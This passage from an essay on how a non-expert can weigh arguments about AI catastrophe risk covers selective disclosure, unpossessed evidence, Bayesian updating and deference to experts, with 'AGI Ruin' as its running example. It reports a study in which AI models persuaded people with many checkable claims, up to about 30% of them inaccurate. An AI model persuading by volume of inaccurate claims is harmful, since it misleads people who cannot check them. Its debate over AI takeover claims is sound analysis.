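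The essay on filtering also warns against dismissing every unwelcome argument as filtered. Someone who already knows the best arguments for her own side has no reason to think that an opponent's one-sided case leaves out others she hasn't heard, so she has to deal with the facts in it. The warning about selection applies most to someone who first hears about a subject from one side, as many people do when they come across a list like "AGI Ruin".

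### Whether the reader needs a rival source

Economists have studied a similar problem, in which a seller can't lie about a product but can keep quiet about its faults. If a buyer knows that a car inspection covers ten items and the seller shows her only seven good results, she can assume that the other three are bad. A seller with eight good results will therefore show all eight, so the buyer learns nearly everything without asking anybody else.

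In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1985) find that a buyer like this, who knows what information exists and what the seller wants, may not need competition between informants. If she is poorly informed or naive, competition isn't generally enough to bring out everything relevant, but it can make up for her lack of knowledge when the informants' interests are sufficiently opposed.

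Unlike the car buyer, a newcomer to AI risk doesn't know what a complete set of considerations would contain, so she can't notice what is missing. She probably also won't be suspicious enough without help. *Adaptive Skepticism in the Face of Uncertainty*, by Koch, Penczynski and Zhang, reports that people in experiments with sellers and buyers often fail to allow for selective disclosure. She needs to hear from people who want to show that the risk is low as well as people who want to show that it's high.

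A reader should read more into an omission when she thinks the author knows the subject well. Rappoport (2025), in *Evidence and skepticism in verifiable disclosure games*, shows that, in a model of verifiable disclosure, expecting an informant to have more evidence makes people more sceptical of whatever the informant discloses. If a newcomer's list ignores an important objection, the newcomer may never have heard of it. Yudkowsky was not a newcomer, so Christiano's complaint that "AGI Ruin" doesn't engage with the most serious hopes for alignment deserves more attention. But Yudkowsky may have had an answer and left it out because he thought those hopes too weak to be worth the space.

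### Evidence she knows about but hasn't seen

The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne calls a more general version of this the problem of unpossessed evidence. According to a review of his book *Knowing Our Limits* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he argues that unless we are serious experts on a subject, there is probably counterevidence we couldn't satisfactorily answer. Once we know this, we should become less confident, unless we have a specific reason to distrust the counterevidence, as we would with research on nicotine addiction that tobacco companies had paid for.

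Evidence we haven't read is a reason to doubt a conclusion when competent people have studied that evidence and still disagree. Few people have read more than a little of the evidence that continents move, but geologists agree that they do, so there is no reason to expect the rest of the evidence to overturn that conclusion. Competent people do disagree about AI risk, and someone who has read one list of arguments has usually not seen what persuaded those who disagree with it.

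Philosophers also dispute how much unpossessed evidence undermines a belief. In *Unpossessed evidence revisited*, Goldberg argues that the thought experiments behind the idea, from a 1973 book by Gilbert Harman, were meant to show only that such evidence can stop a belief from being knowledge, even if the belief is still justified. This dispute matters less to a reader who works with credences, because she knows that competent critics exist and roughly what they concluded, which is itself evidence.

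A reader who has seen only a case for catastrophe can expect much of what she hasn't read to count against that case, and she should allow for this before she reads the rest.

### Whether people have searched both sides equally

Filtering can happen even if every author is fair. Sempere argues that a small, intelligent community has spent a lot of time producing arguments for AI risk, and that no community has put the same effort into arguments against it. People who think the idea is absurd usually work on something else, so the best arguments against it may be ones that nobody has spent years developing.

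Sempere quotes a fellow forecaster's comparison with Christian apologists. Far more people argue full-time for Christianity than against it, so its defenders will seem to be winning the debate whether or not they are right. The forecaster adds that this effect doesn't show that a view is false, since defenders of evolution also built up large collections of rebuttals to creationists. Sempere puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at around 10%, and thinks people who give 70% or 80% within our lifetimes are probably wrong.

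One commenter replied that people may have put more effort into arguing against AI risk than for it, although much of that effort was the shallow kind that goes into winning a casual argument or writing an opinion piece. The commenter also thought that unequal effort matters less as a subject gets older, because ten times the effort makes a big difference in finding the tenth argument but not the thousandth.

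As a made-up example, suppose there are 50 good arguments on each side, and each unit of effort spent on a side finds a fifth of that side's arguments not yet found. After ten units on the first side and one on the second, people have found about 45 arguments for the first and 10 for the second. After a hundred units on the first and ten on the second, they have found all 50 for the first and about 45 for the second. The ratio of effort is ten to one in both cases, but the debate looks nearly balanced in the second case.

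Swoboda and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* that scepticism about existential risk from AI had received little rigorous treatment despite extensive media coverage. They also note that critics in the popular press often say the subject distracts from more pressing problems. Even if that is a good reason to talk about something else, it has no bearing on whether catastrophe is coming. Both observations support Sempere on the search for counterarguments, at least up to 2025. Philosophers have since published careful exchanges, such as the one between Cappelen and colleagues and their critics, so the imbalance is probably shrinking. It still makes sense to discount a one-sided list somewhat, and to discount it less after reading good work on the other side.

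### How to look for the missing side

She can start with the tree of claims, which shows what the missing arguments would have to be about. For each way to avoid catastrophe that the list tries to rule out, such as a worldwide halt or several AIs holding one another in check, she can look for the best defence by someone who has read the case against it. If she finds no serious defender, the idea may be hopeless or nobody may have looked into it, and she should note which she thinks is true.

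She should prefer a few strong critics to a broad sample, because most of what people have written will be weak. Two choices are Christiano's list of disagreements and AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk), which sets out both the case for catastrophe, step by step, and the objections to it. A critic who can state the case properly is less likely to waste her time on misunderstandings.

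She should check whatever she finds the same way she checked the original list. If she checks eight points from a pessimist, she should check about eight from a sceptic, chosen by the same method. Otherwise she will know of two errors on one side and none on the other only because she looked for errors on one side. She could also ask a researcher who lost interest in AI risk why, since people who leave a subject seldom write down their reasons.

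She can also roughly estimate how many objections she hasn't come across, with a method biologists use to count fish. They catch and mark some fish, put them back, and see what share of the next catch is marked. Suppose one critic raises 20 distinct objections and another raises 15, 10 of which the first also raised. The first critic found two-thirds of the second critic's objections. If the first critic also found about two-thirds of all the objections, there are about 30 in total. The two critics raised 25 between them, so about five remain that neither mentioned.

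This works only if the critics came up with their objections separately. If one had read the other, their objections will overlap more, and the estimate of how many are missing will be too low. Some of the DeepMind team's comments on "AGI Ruin" cite Christiano, for instance, so a reader who used those two sources would probably conclude too soon that she had heard nearly every objection.

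## How much it means that you cannot refute an argument

After reading both sides, a reader who doesn't know the field may still find an argument for catastrophe convincing and be unable to find a flaw in it. How much it should change her view depends on how often false arguments also convince her.

### Velikovsky and his rivals

In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013), Scott Alexander describes reading books of pseudohistory when he was young. He thought the best was Immanuel Velikovsky's *Ages in Chaos*, which seemed so obviously correct that he could hardly bring himself to look for rebuttals. When he did read the rebuttals, they seemed so devastating that he couldn't believe he had ever been taken in. Then he read the replies to the rebuttals and believed Velikovsky again, and this went on for several more rounds.

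Alexander got out of this by reading other cranks. Some were almost as persuasive as Velikovsky, but their theories contradicted one another. The story of Noah's Flood can't be a memory of both the fall of Atlantis and a change in the Earth's orbit. Since all these theories had seemed practically proven and at least some were false, he concluded that he was gullible about ancient history. He now accepts what professors of archaeology believe. If somebody offers him a good argument that they are wrong about the early Bronze Age, he will agree that it makes sense but refuse to change his mind.

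He uses the term "epistemic learned helplessness" for declining to be moved by arguments in a field where false ones sound as convincing to you as true ones. He justifies this with Bayesian reasoning. If true and false arguments are equally convincing to him, finding one convincing is no evidence either way, so he should keep the credence he started with.

By reading the rival theories, Alexander roughly measured his gullibility. If five theories exclude one another, at least four are false, so anyone who finds all five convincing knows that false theories in that field usually convince them. But he had been reading some of the best books in a notoriously deceptive genre, so his result doesn't apply to arguments in general. He says he still trusts his own reasoning in most other cases.

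He thinks most people should trust their own reasoning less. In his view, taking ideas seriously is the wrong strategy for 99% of people 99% of the time, and people should learn it last, after they have learned to tell which ideas are correct. He admits that the policy has a drawback. People who never develop this helplessness are more likely to become terrorists or homeopaths, but only they can discover that something basic is wrong and get others to consider it.

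### The likelihood ratio of being convinced

Suppose the reader gives an argument a 10% chance of being right before she reads it, and that right arguments convince her 90% of the time. Her credence afterwards depends on how often wrong ones do:

| Wrong arguments convince her | Likelihood ratio if convinced | Credence if convinced | Credence if not convinced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of the time | 1 | 10% | 10% |
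| 60% of the time | 1.5 | 14% | 2.7% |
| 10% of the time | 9 | 50% | 1.2% |

Alexander puts himself in the first row for ancient history. Most readers of an argument about AI are probably near the second. A reader in that row is easily persuaded, so being convinced hardly raises her credence, but failing to be convinced cuts it to about a quarter.

She can't make up for a low ratio by counting many arguments. If she started at 10% and treated her reaction to each of the 43 points in "AGI Ruin" as separate evidence of catastrophe with a ratio of 1.5, she would end up with odds of more than four million to one in favour. This would be a mistake because her reactions aren't independent. If she is gullible about machine learning, that will affect her reaction to every point that concerns it.

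Alexander goes further than his own reasoning supports when he says he would refuse to admit "even the slightest possibility" that the other person is right. A likelihood ratio of 1 leaves a credence unchanged, so a reader who thought catastrophe 10% likely before opening "AGI Ruin", and decides that she can't judge any of it, should still think it 10% likely, which is a high probability for an event that would kill everybody.

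### When the policy does harm

A reader who ignores convincing arguments will ignore true warnings along with the false ones. She can reduce this risk by deciding separately what to believe and what to look into. An argument that raises her credence only from 10% to 14% may still justify many hours of checking if its conclusion is that everybody will die. Alexander doesn't even want to hear new arguments about the Bronze Age, which is sensible because he loses very little by being wrong about it.

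Some commenters on Alexander's essay thought he had given up too easily. One had been confused about advanced AI, so they read papers and textbooks, talked to friends who did AI research, and ended up with a picture they thought was more or less accurate. Another commenter replied that they knew people with science PhDs who sounded just as self-aware and confident but thought global warming was a hoax.

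Chris Hallquist, who had followed the debate over creationism, said that after enough replies and counter-replies it becomes clear who is right. Alexander answered that creationism is a special case, because hardly anyone starts out unsure about evolution and experts have rebutted creationist arguments point by point, whereas historians rarely answer pseudohistorians. Readers of "AGI Ruin" are better served by experts than readers of the pseudohistorian Velikovsky, because Christiano and the DeepMind team both answered it in detail.

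Alexander also agreed that questions people can easily test are the least vulnerable to cranks. The policy therefore suits the points on a list that are hard to test much better than those that are easy. A reader can check whether AI has overtaken people at Go, but she can't tell a good argument from a bad one about whether alignment has a simple core.

People can apply this attitude too widely. A LessWrong commenter argued that it is right in a field where your own understanding is no better than the average rival view, but corrosive as a response to anything hard. The commenter worried most about alignment researchers, who can't follow a thought very far if they keep stopping to remember that somebody clever disagrees. Another person replied that they think through exotic hypotheticals all the time without needing to be confident in them. Someone who only wants a credence can likewise follow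 the argument to the end as if it were true, then decide how much to believe it.

She can test which row of the table she is in. A friend or an AI model could prepare 20 short essays on obscure questions with known answers, ten arguing for the truth and ten for a falsehood, in fields as unfamiliar to her as machine learning. She notes which essays convince her before looking at the answers. If nine of the true ones and six of the false ones convince her, her ratio is about 1.5. The real figure for "AGI Ruin" is probably lower, because Yudkowsky had two decades to work on his arguments and would be persuasive even where he was wrong.

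### Rejecting a premise because of the conclusion

A reader can reject an argument without finding the flaw in it. If the premises imply the conclusion, any reason to doubt the conclusion is also a reason to doubt at least one of the premises. Gwern's essay *One Man's Modus Ponens* collects examples of this reasoning. The most famous comes from the philosopher G. E. Moore, who was surer that he had a hand than of any premise in the arguments that the external world doesn't exist.

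Suppose an argument for catastrophe has four independent premises, and a reader finds each one 90% likely. The chance that all four are true is then about 66%. A conclusion is at least as probable as the premises that imply it, so if she came to the argument thinking catastrophe only 10% likely, her estimates are inconsistent. She has to raise the 10% or lower the 66%. Logic doesn't determine which, so she has to judge which estimate is better supported.

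Moore could see his hand. Humanity's survival of earlier technologies is much weaker evidence that it will survive AI. So she may reasonably lower her credence in the premises, but she can't reject them with Moore's confidence. The essay also warns that the same reasoning can protect any belief from any evidence. Its example is the philosopher Alvin Plantinga, who holds that a Christian need not give up faith in the resurrection because of what biologists know about death.

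The possibility of an undetected mistake also limits how confident an extreme argument should make the reader. The philosopher Derek Parfit, discussing why the universe allows life, suggested that even atheists should find God more probable than a coincidence with a chance below one in a billion billion. The critic William Flesch replied that a mistake by the cosmologists is far more probable than either. Suppose an argument implies that the risk from AI is 99.9%, and the reader thinks there is a 20% chance it contains an unnoticed error. If she would put the risk at 10% without the argument, her credence should be about 82%.

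### Arguments that once seemed absurd

One LessWrong user was worried about AI largely because the counterarguments seemed so poor, and wanted to know how far to trust that feeling. They asked other readers for past arguments that most people had found ridiculous but that had no good rebuttal at the time, and asked whether each had turned out to be true. They hoped to get a number, such as the share that had been right, and apply it to Yudkowsky's arguments.

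People suggested many ideas that were later vindicated, including the Earth's motion round the sun, germ theory and plate tectonics. Failures were harder to find. The person who offered the longest list explained that false ideas, such as phlogiston, now have good counterarguments, so it is difficult to tell whether any existed at the time.

One commenter said that before birth rates fell, the reply to Malthus's predictions about overpopulation amounted to "somehow it will be fine", and it mostly was. Bertrand Russell argued during the Cold War that nuclear weapons would lead to human extinction, a return to barbarism or a world government. Nobody in the thread produced a counterargument from the period, yet none of the three outcomes has happened. As with the argument about AI, critics of both arguments had no detailed account of how things would turn out well.

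The thread can't supply the number its author wanted, because people remember strange ideas that triumphed and forget those nobody thought worth rebutting. People also disagree about which ideas belong on the list. One asked whether anybody had ever found a round Earth ridiculous. And if an argument for human extinction had been right, nobody would be here to add it to the list. This last bias matters less for Russell, since two of his three outcomes would have left survivors to notice that he was right.

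A law student who commented on the 2019 repost of Alexander's essay gave an example of good arguments doing great harm. While researching the history of eugenics, the student found that almost everybody involved had very convincing legal and scientific arguments for compulsory sterilisation. When the US Supreme Court upheld a sterilisation law in *Buck v. Bell*, only Justice Pierce Butler dissented. He was right, but he gave no reasons, so he left no rebuttal that could have persuaded anyone else.

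These examples at least rule out the two simplest policies, which are to believe every argument you can't refute and to dismiss every argument that sounds absurd. Following them would have led people to believe Malthus and Russell, who were wrong, and to dismiss germ theory, which was right.

### What people find compelling about AI risk

Katja Grace and Nathan Young, who wrote AI Impacts' list of ten arguments, tested the arguments in a poll of about 570 Americans. Each person estimated the chance that very advanced AI would drive humanity extinct or substantially disempower it, then read one argument, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and estimated the chance again. Some people read a control argument. Grace and Young introduced it as a reason why AI might threaten humanity, but its only claim was that AI might contribute a lot to making music.

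The music argument ranked third out of eleven for how compelling people found it, but third from the bottom for how much it changed their estimates. One commenter suggested that people had rated it highly because it is a good argument that AI will make music. If so, they were making the same distinction as the DeepMind team, between whether a point is true and whether it supports the conclusion, but couldn't express it when asked only how compelling the argument was. A reader who asks herself whether a point is compelling may also be answering the wrong question, so it is safer for her to write down her credence in catastrophe before and after considering the point.

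The real arguments didn't change people's estimates much either. In the main poll of 500 people, 20% raised their estimates, 15% lowered them and 65% gave the same answer, for an average rise of about 1.3 percentage points. In an earlier, much smaller poll that listed counterarguments under each argument, 21 people lowered their estimates, seven raised them and 12 kept them the same. Grace and Young think the counterarguments caused the difference, since estimates rose overall without them.

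They call the polls small and scrappy. The main round had about 45 people per argument, so the exact rankings don't mean much. Some answers are also hard to interpret. For example, one participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 but cut their estimate from 26% to zero.

### The number of arguments

A long list may persuade people partly by being long. In 1984 the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo asked students to read either three or nine arguments, either strong or weak, for making final-year students pass an extra exam. They told some students that the exam might begin the next year, which would affect them, and others that it wouldn't begin for ten years. According to a Japanese summary of the experiment, students whom the exam wouldn't affect responded to the number of arguments and not their quality, while for the other students, extra arguments helped if they were strong and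 backfired if they were weak.

A reader who cares a lot about whether AI will kill her may still judge the arguments by how many there are. In *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion*, Petty and Cacioppo explain that people need the ability to evaluate a message as well as the motivation. Without that ability, even a highly motivated person may rely on simple cues, such as the number of arguments. Wood, Kallgren and Priesler (1985), in *Access to attitude relevant information in memory as a determinant of persuasion*, likewise describe a rule of thumb by which longer messages seem more believable. The reader of "AGI Ruin" is highly motivated but unable to judge most of its 43 points.

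Other experiments found that longer lists of arguments were more persuasive in some settings but not others. Chaiken (1980) found that six arguments were more persuasive than two, but only to people who were involved in the issue. *Relationship between Involvement in an Issue and Number of Arguments* reports a later experiment that compared nine arguments with three and found no significant effect of number. Its arguments were of middling quality, and the researchers suspected that a question about the final exam had made all the students read carefully.

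*A Normative and Empirical Approach to Petty and Cacioppo's 'Strong' and 'Weak' Arguments* (2002) explains that a "strong" argument in these experiments is one that makes people think favourable thoughts, whether or not it is sound. The careful students were therefore better at following persuasive arguments, but not necessarily at finding the truth.

The reader can test herself for this effect. With the made-up list of 40 points, she would copy the four that the conclusion depends on onto a separate page, with the best reason for each, and ask how convincing the case looks. If it looks much weaker without the other 36, and those gave no independent support, she was being persuaded by the number of points. She should also watch for the same claim in different words, because experiments have found that repetition makes both strong and weak arguments more persuasive to people who aren't thinking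 hard about them.

### AI models that argue with lots of facts

Quantity also mattered in the largest study of persuasion by AI. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults each talked to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. They rated their agreement with a position on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation, which lasted about nine minutes on average. The researchers told the models to argue in different ways, such as telling stories, appealing to the person's moral values, or giving facts and evidence.

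Telling models to use facts and evidence worked best, moving people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models simply told to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring the argument to the individual, which many people had feared, added less than half a point. Across instructions, each extra checkable claim was associated with 0.3 more points of persuasion.

Hackenburg and colleagues checked the claims. Most were accurate, but the methods that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. When a March 2025 version of GPT-4o was given the facts-and-evidence instruction, its claims per conversation rose from fewer than ten to more than 25, and the share that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instruction, about 30% of claims were inaccurate.

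Apparently people respond to the number of factual claims, whether or not they are true, and a model that has to make a lot of them gets more of them wrong. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it said more false things but was no more persuasive. The models in the study are far behind today's, so the percentages are out of date, and the study was about political opinions, not forecasts. But with any model, a listener can't check 25 claims in nine minutes, so she responds to how many there are.

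If the reader discusses the list with an AI model, she should therefore ask for the one or two best reasons and check those. She should also put less weight on being convinced by a conversation than by a text, because a conversation gives her less time to think. In this study, conversations with two of the models were also 41% and 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. A month after talking to GPT-4o, people still showed more than a third of the original change in their views.

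### Whether a bad argument counts against its conclusion

A reader may instead find the case for catastrophe unconvincing. Even if they refuted it, any risk that doesn't depend on that argument would remain. *One Man's Modus Ponens* quotes the philosopher Gary Drescher, who distinguishes two ways to rebut an argument. You can "invalidate" it by finding a false premise or a step that doesn't follow, or "counter" it by giving a separate argument for the opposite conclusion. Drescher thinks a firm rebuttal needs both, and that people who only counter one another can argue indefinitely without settling the question.

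In 2025, the blogger known as Bentham's Bulldog reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Soares, and found its evidence inconclusive. A defender of the book objected that "lack of proof" is a fact about the available arguments and not about the world. Before there were telescopes, a wild idea about the planets might have been true even if the philosophical argument offered for it was muddled. The defender thought that a person who doubts such an idea should say they found it improbable to begin with.

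A critic replied that the book was different because leading experts had written it and had presumably collected the best arguments they could find. If even their case is unconvincing, the critic said, that is stronger evidence against the conclusion than a casual look would provide. The defender granted that weak evidence can count against a claim, but only if the claim leads us to expect strong evidence. "It is obvious that everyone will die" would lead us to expect it, but "Everyone will die" might not, since the danger comes from machines that don't exist yet, and MIRI expects it to be hard to get agreement before they do.

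Suppose the reader starts out 20% confident that catastrophe is coming, and thinks a book like this has a 60% chance of convincing her if it is and a 40% chance if it isn't. If the book convinces her, her confidence rises to 27%. If it doesn't, her confidence must fall to 14%. As with any check, one result can raise her confidence only if the opposite result would lower it. Both changes would be smaller if the two chances were closer together.

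The defender is right that an inconclusive case may be very weak evidence against a claim, and the critic is right that it must be some evidence if a conclusive case would have supported the claim. The book is short and written for the general public, so whether its case is conclusive matters little. The failure of a long technical case by the same authors would be stronger evidence. A bad argument from a random enthusiast is almost no evidence against a claim, since true and false claims both attract plenty of bad arguments.

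### Whether failed rebuttals count for it

In *The failure of counter-arguments argument*, Stuart Armstrong, a researcher who worked on AI risk, suggests that non-experts can judge an argument they can't test by looking at how its critics have fared. A reader who can't find a flaw may simply lack the knowledge to see it, but she has much better evidence for the argument if many knowledgeable people have also looked for a flaw and failed. Armstrong thought that critics of the case for AI risk had consistently failed, and that 70% of the case's strength came from their failure and 30% from the argument itself.

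Failing to refute an argument is stronger evidence for it the harder critics have tried. Suppose a reader gives an argument a 10% chance of being sound, and a sound argument would survive criticism 95% of the time. If capable critics have worked on it for years, a flawed argument might survive only 40% of the time, and survival would raise her estimate to 21%. If few capable people have tried, a flawed argument might survive 90% of the time, and her estimate should barely change. Armstrong admitted that the most prominent people in AI hadn't yet "taken a really good swing at it", and a commenter added that the arguments were scattered across so many long posts that critics could hardly find them.

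One commenter pointed out that if experts' failure to refute an argument counts for it, their remaining unconvinced must count against it. Armstrong accepted this as a small worry, but at the time he could think of only one person, the economist Robin Hanson, who had seriously engaged with the arguments and still rejected them. Another commenter thought that a hundred experts making the same flawed objection should be little more evidence for an argument than a few experts making it. Armstrong disagreed, because so many experts repeating it would suggest that they had no better objection. But they might all have stopped at the first one that came to mind.

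The most serious difficulty with Armstrong's test is deciding whether a rebuttal has failed. One commenter observed that creationists also find the rebuttals of creationism unconvincing, and Armstrong conceded that the decision was a judgement call. Alexander couldn't make that judgement about Velikovsky. Halfway through his reading, when the replies to the critics had just won him over, he would have said that Velikovsky had passed the test.

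When critics examine a point and concede it, even a reader who can't judge rebuttals can learn from that, because she doesn't have to decide who won. For example, the DeepMind team mostly accepted that an unaligned superintelligence could easily take over, but rejected the claim that somebody must perform a single drastic act to prevent it. Their rejection lowers her credence in the second claim. Their concession raises her credence in the first, though by less than if it had come from people who thought the whole subject was nonsense.

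## Deciding whom to trust on points you cannot check

A reader can't settle some points however long she works on them. For instance, she can't tell whether Yudkowsky is right in point 22 that intelligence has a simple core and alignment doesn't, but she may be able to tell who is likely to be right. Deferring to someone means adopting their credence, or moving towards it, because they hold it.

### Good reasons to think somebody else has good reasons

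In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) lists things he believes without having the evidence, such as that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car keeps stalling because of the carburettor. He could collect the evidence for some of them, but life is too short to do it for all, and he suspects he could never follow the mathematics behind relativity. He argues that these beliefs can still be rational, because a layperson has good reason to believe something if she has good reason to think that somebody else has good reason to believe it.

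Scientists depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig's example is a particle physics paper with 99 authors. The team spent about 50 person-years on equipment and another 50 collecting data, then searched through more than two million pictures to find 47 events of the kind they wanted. Many of the authors wouldn't know how their colleagues had arrived at a given number in the paper.

Hardwig concludes that it is sometimes irrational to think for yourself. A layperson may raise objections, but she has to let the experts decide whether they are any good. She may refuse to defer if she has reason to think an expert has a stake in the answer, is lying, or is covering for colleagues. These suspicions matter more to her than to another expert, because another expert can test the argument.

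Hardwig has little to offer when even the best experts disagree, as they do about AI. He says the layperson must then suspend belief or, if she can't, decide on some non-rational basis. A reader who works with credences can do better by starting somewhere in the middle and adjusting for anything she learns about the experts themselves.

### Two researchers and five kinds of evidence

*Experts* (Goldman 2001) describes five kinds of evidence a novice might have about two rival experts: their arguments, how many other experts agree with each, what other experts think of them, their interests and biases, and their track records. Yudkowsky and Christiano are a good test case because they disagree about whether there will be a useful period when AI is strong enough to help with alignment research but too weak to kill everyone, and most readers can't settle that for themselves.

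A novice who can't judge the arguments can still watch how the two experts argue. If one answers everything the other brings up, and the other never manages a reply, Goldman thinks this is some sign that the first knows more. He warns that speed and polish are poor signs, because people can practise them. This test doesn't separate Yudkowsky and Christiano very well. Christiano answered the list at length, which looks good, but one of his objections to point 13 overlooked a reply already in Yudkowsky's text. And, as with Armstrong's test, a novice often can't tell whether a reply has succeeded.

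Christiano has the stronger credentials, having helped develop a standard way of training AI, while Yudkowsky has no traditional credentials. That is some reason to trust Christiano more on questions about training. But Goldman points out that a credential ultimately shows that a field's established authorities were satisfied with someone's grasp of its methods and basic facts. There are no such authorities on what happens when AI becomes far more capable than people.

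A source's interests are often the easiest thing to find out about it. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs in which 38% of reports sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. The companies may also have picked more promising drugs to study. AI companies pay many of the researchers who comment on AI risk, and the companies could lose a lot of money if governments restricted their work. But an organisation like MIRI would lose its purpose if the risk turned out to be small. When both sides have something to lose, bias is a reason to trust each of them less, and it doesn't help much in choosing between them. Statements against the speaker's own interest are more informative, although a company researcher who warns that AI could kill everyone also makes the company's products sound powerful.

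Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of which experts to trust. He argues that a novice can judge them because a claim she can't check when it is made may be easy to check later. Only an astronomer can work out in advance whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day can look up and see. Some philosophers object that using Goldman's tests properly takes the expertise that a novice lacks. This seems right about judging a debate, but not about checking whether an eclipse happened.

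Nobody can check predictions of AI catastrophe in time, so the reader has to judge forecasters by their predictions about earlier steps, such as how much computing power AI would need.

### When a second expert adds nothing

It seems obvious that two experts who agree are better evidence than one, but Goldman shows that this isn't always true. If a first expert believes a claim and a second one agrees, the likelihood ratio for the claim is:

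the first expert's ratio × (chance the second agrees if the claim is true ÷ chance the second agrees if it is false)

Both chances are conditional on the first expert already believing the claim. If the second expert would be just as likely to go along with the first whether or not the claim was true, the two chances are equal and cancel out.

Suppose a researcher accepts 80% of the true claims in her field and 40% of the false ones. She is twice as likely to accept a claim if it is true, so her acceptance raises a credence of 20% to 33%. A colleague who repeats 90% of whatever she believes, true or false, adds no evidence, and neither do ten more like him. But if another colleague checks her reasoning and agrees with 90% of her true beliefs and only 60% of her false ones, he is 1.5 times as likely to agree when she is right, and his agreement raises the credence to 43%.

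A second expert doesn't need to have worked in isolation for their agreement to count as evidence. Goldman allows that they may hear the first expert's reasons, look for objections the first never considered, and still come to agree. So a researcher's agreement can be evidence for Yudkowsky's view even if Yudkowsky persuaded them, as long as his mistakes would have kept them from agreeing.

Coady replies in *When experts disagree* that dependent opinions can add evidence, and that Goldman's proof to the contrary rests on an illegitimate assumption. Such opinions might add evidence if, for example, people choose carefully whom to follow. If ten good physicists all defer to the same colleague on some subject, that is a reason to think well of her, even if they repeat everything she says. But the evidence is their choice of whom to follow, so a reader should count it only once, and not again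 for each new claim on which the ten agree with her.

Numbers can also mislead when the larger group is less careful. Goldman wouldn't give creationists more weight than evolutionary scientists even if creationists outnumbered them, because he thinks creationists depend more on a few leaders for their opinions.

### Whether to replace your own view or add to it

Philosophers disagree about what the reader should do with her own opinion on a point when she has found an expert who is better at judging it.

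In *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics*, Linda Zagzebski (2014) sets out to show that belief on authority can be rational even for people who value thinking for themselves. She thinks an authority's belief should replace a layperson's own reasons. The layperson still has those reasons but doesn't weigh them against the authority's belief, just as a driver who stops at a red light doesn't weigh the law against being in a hurry.

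The main argument for letting an authority's judgment replace your own comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. If you make up your own mind first and then give the authority some extra weight, you will still sometimes overrule it, and when you do, you will make mistakes at your own, higher rate. Zagzebski cites an experiment in which people and rats predict whether a light will be red or green. If it is green 75% of the time, rats learn to choose green every time and are right 75% of the time. People choose green only about 75% of the time, which would make them right about 62.5% of the time.

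Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, argues that an expert's opinion is one piece of evidence among others. She says that on Zagzebski's view, a cult member could rationally believe whatever the leaders taught, because the member would judge them using beliefs that came from the cult. Zagzebski says that a patient whose doctor told them to take 4,000 pills an hour would stop regarding the doctor as an authority. Lackey replies that the patient can notice the problem only by comparing the advice with what they already know, and that this is weighing evidence. She also thinks that following an expert except when the expert is obviously wrong would work better than following the expert every time.

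Lackey seems to be right, and a calculation shows how much of Raz's argument still holds. Suppose the reader starts at even odds on a claim, the expert is right 90% of the time, she is right 60% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The expert thinks the claim is true and she thinks it is false. Her odds that it is true should be 9/1 × 2/3, or 6:1, which is a probability of 86%. She sides with the expert, as she always would in this example, so she gets as many answers right as if she had ignored her own opinion. She is slightly less confident than the 90% she would have reached by ignoring it. Raz's argument does hold against people who give their own opinion too much weight, as many people probably do.

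The two views differ much more when experts disagree. If a second expert who is also right 90% of the time thinks the claim is false, the experts' opinions cancel out, leaving the reader with only her own weak judgement. Zagzebski's view gives her no obvious way to use that judgement.

Lackey also recommends choosing experts partly by how well they explain things, how open-minded they are and how they handle questions. This is risky advice for a reader of "AGI Ruin", since a clear and patient person is more convincing whether right or wrong. But follow-up questions are a good way to find out whether an expert has thought about a point or is only repeating someone else. Lackey describes a cancer specialist who gives a patient a diagnosis purely on a colleague's word, and so can't answer the patient's questions about it.

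### Huemer's argument against weighing it up yourself

Michael Huemer's *Is Critical Thinking Epistemically Responsible?* (2005) is a more direct challenge to readers who want to judge the arguments themselves. He compares three ways an ordinary person can respond to a controversial question that experts have studied. She can believe what most of the experts believe, suspend judgement, or examine the arguments from all sides and decide for herself. He argues that the last is never the best choice. The experts are at least as clever as she is and have spent far longer on the question, so if most of them agree, she is more likely to be right if she believes them. If they are too divided for that to be reliable, her own verdict would be even less reliable, and she should suspend judgement.

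One reply to Huemer is that sensible deference already requires critical thinking, because a reader has to decide who the experts are and whether to believe them. Vaidya (2013) holds that nobody can rationally accept a claim without at least minimal critical thinking. Huemer could accept both replies, since judging whether a person is reliable is different from judging their argument.

In *Me vs Huemer*, the economist David Friedman considers the same question as Huemer but defends deciding for yourself. In the discussion that followed, they turned to Paul Krugman's change of mind about the minimum wage. Huemer pointed out that Friedman hadn't set out the economic arguments. Friedman had instead mentioned what most economists think, noted that Krugman used to agree with them, and suggested why Krugman might now be biased. That is much closer to using Goldman's list than to working out the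 answer.

Huemer's argument is strong where experts agree. Where they disagree, a reader who has to act can't really suspend judgement, and any credence she picks will reflect some view about who is right. Her own-view credence is the one she reaches from the arguments alone, while her all-things-considered credence also takes into account what other people believe. Huemer gives her a good reason not to rely on her own-view credence, but no reason to avoid forming one.

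Experts also need credences that reflect their own views, before they defer to anyone, or there would be nothing worth deferring to. The AI researcher Richard Ngo worries about circles in which everyone defers to everyone else. In *Making decisions using multiple worldviews* (2022), he thinks that people who talk about their own views give others more distinct perspectives to draw on. Suppose two experts privately put a risk at 90% and 10%, and each moves halfway towards the other. Both will now report 50%, and a reader who sees only the reports will think they agree. She should find out whether an expert's credence reflects the expert's own view or has already been adjusted towards other people's.

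### Which experts to ask

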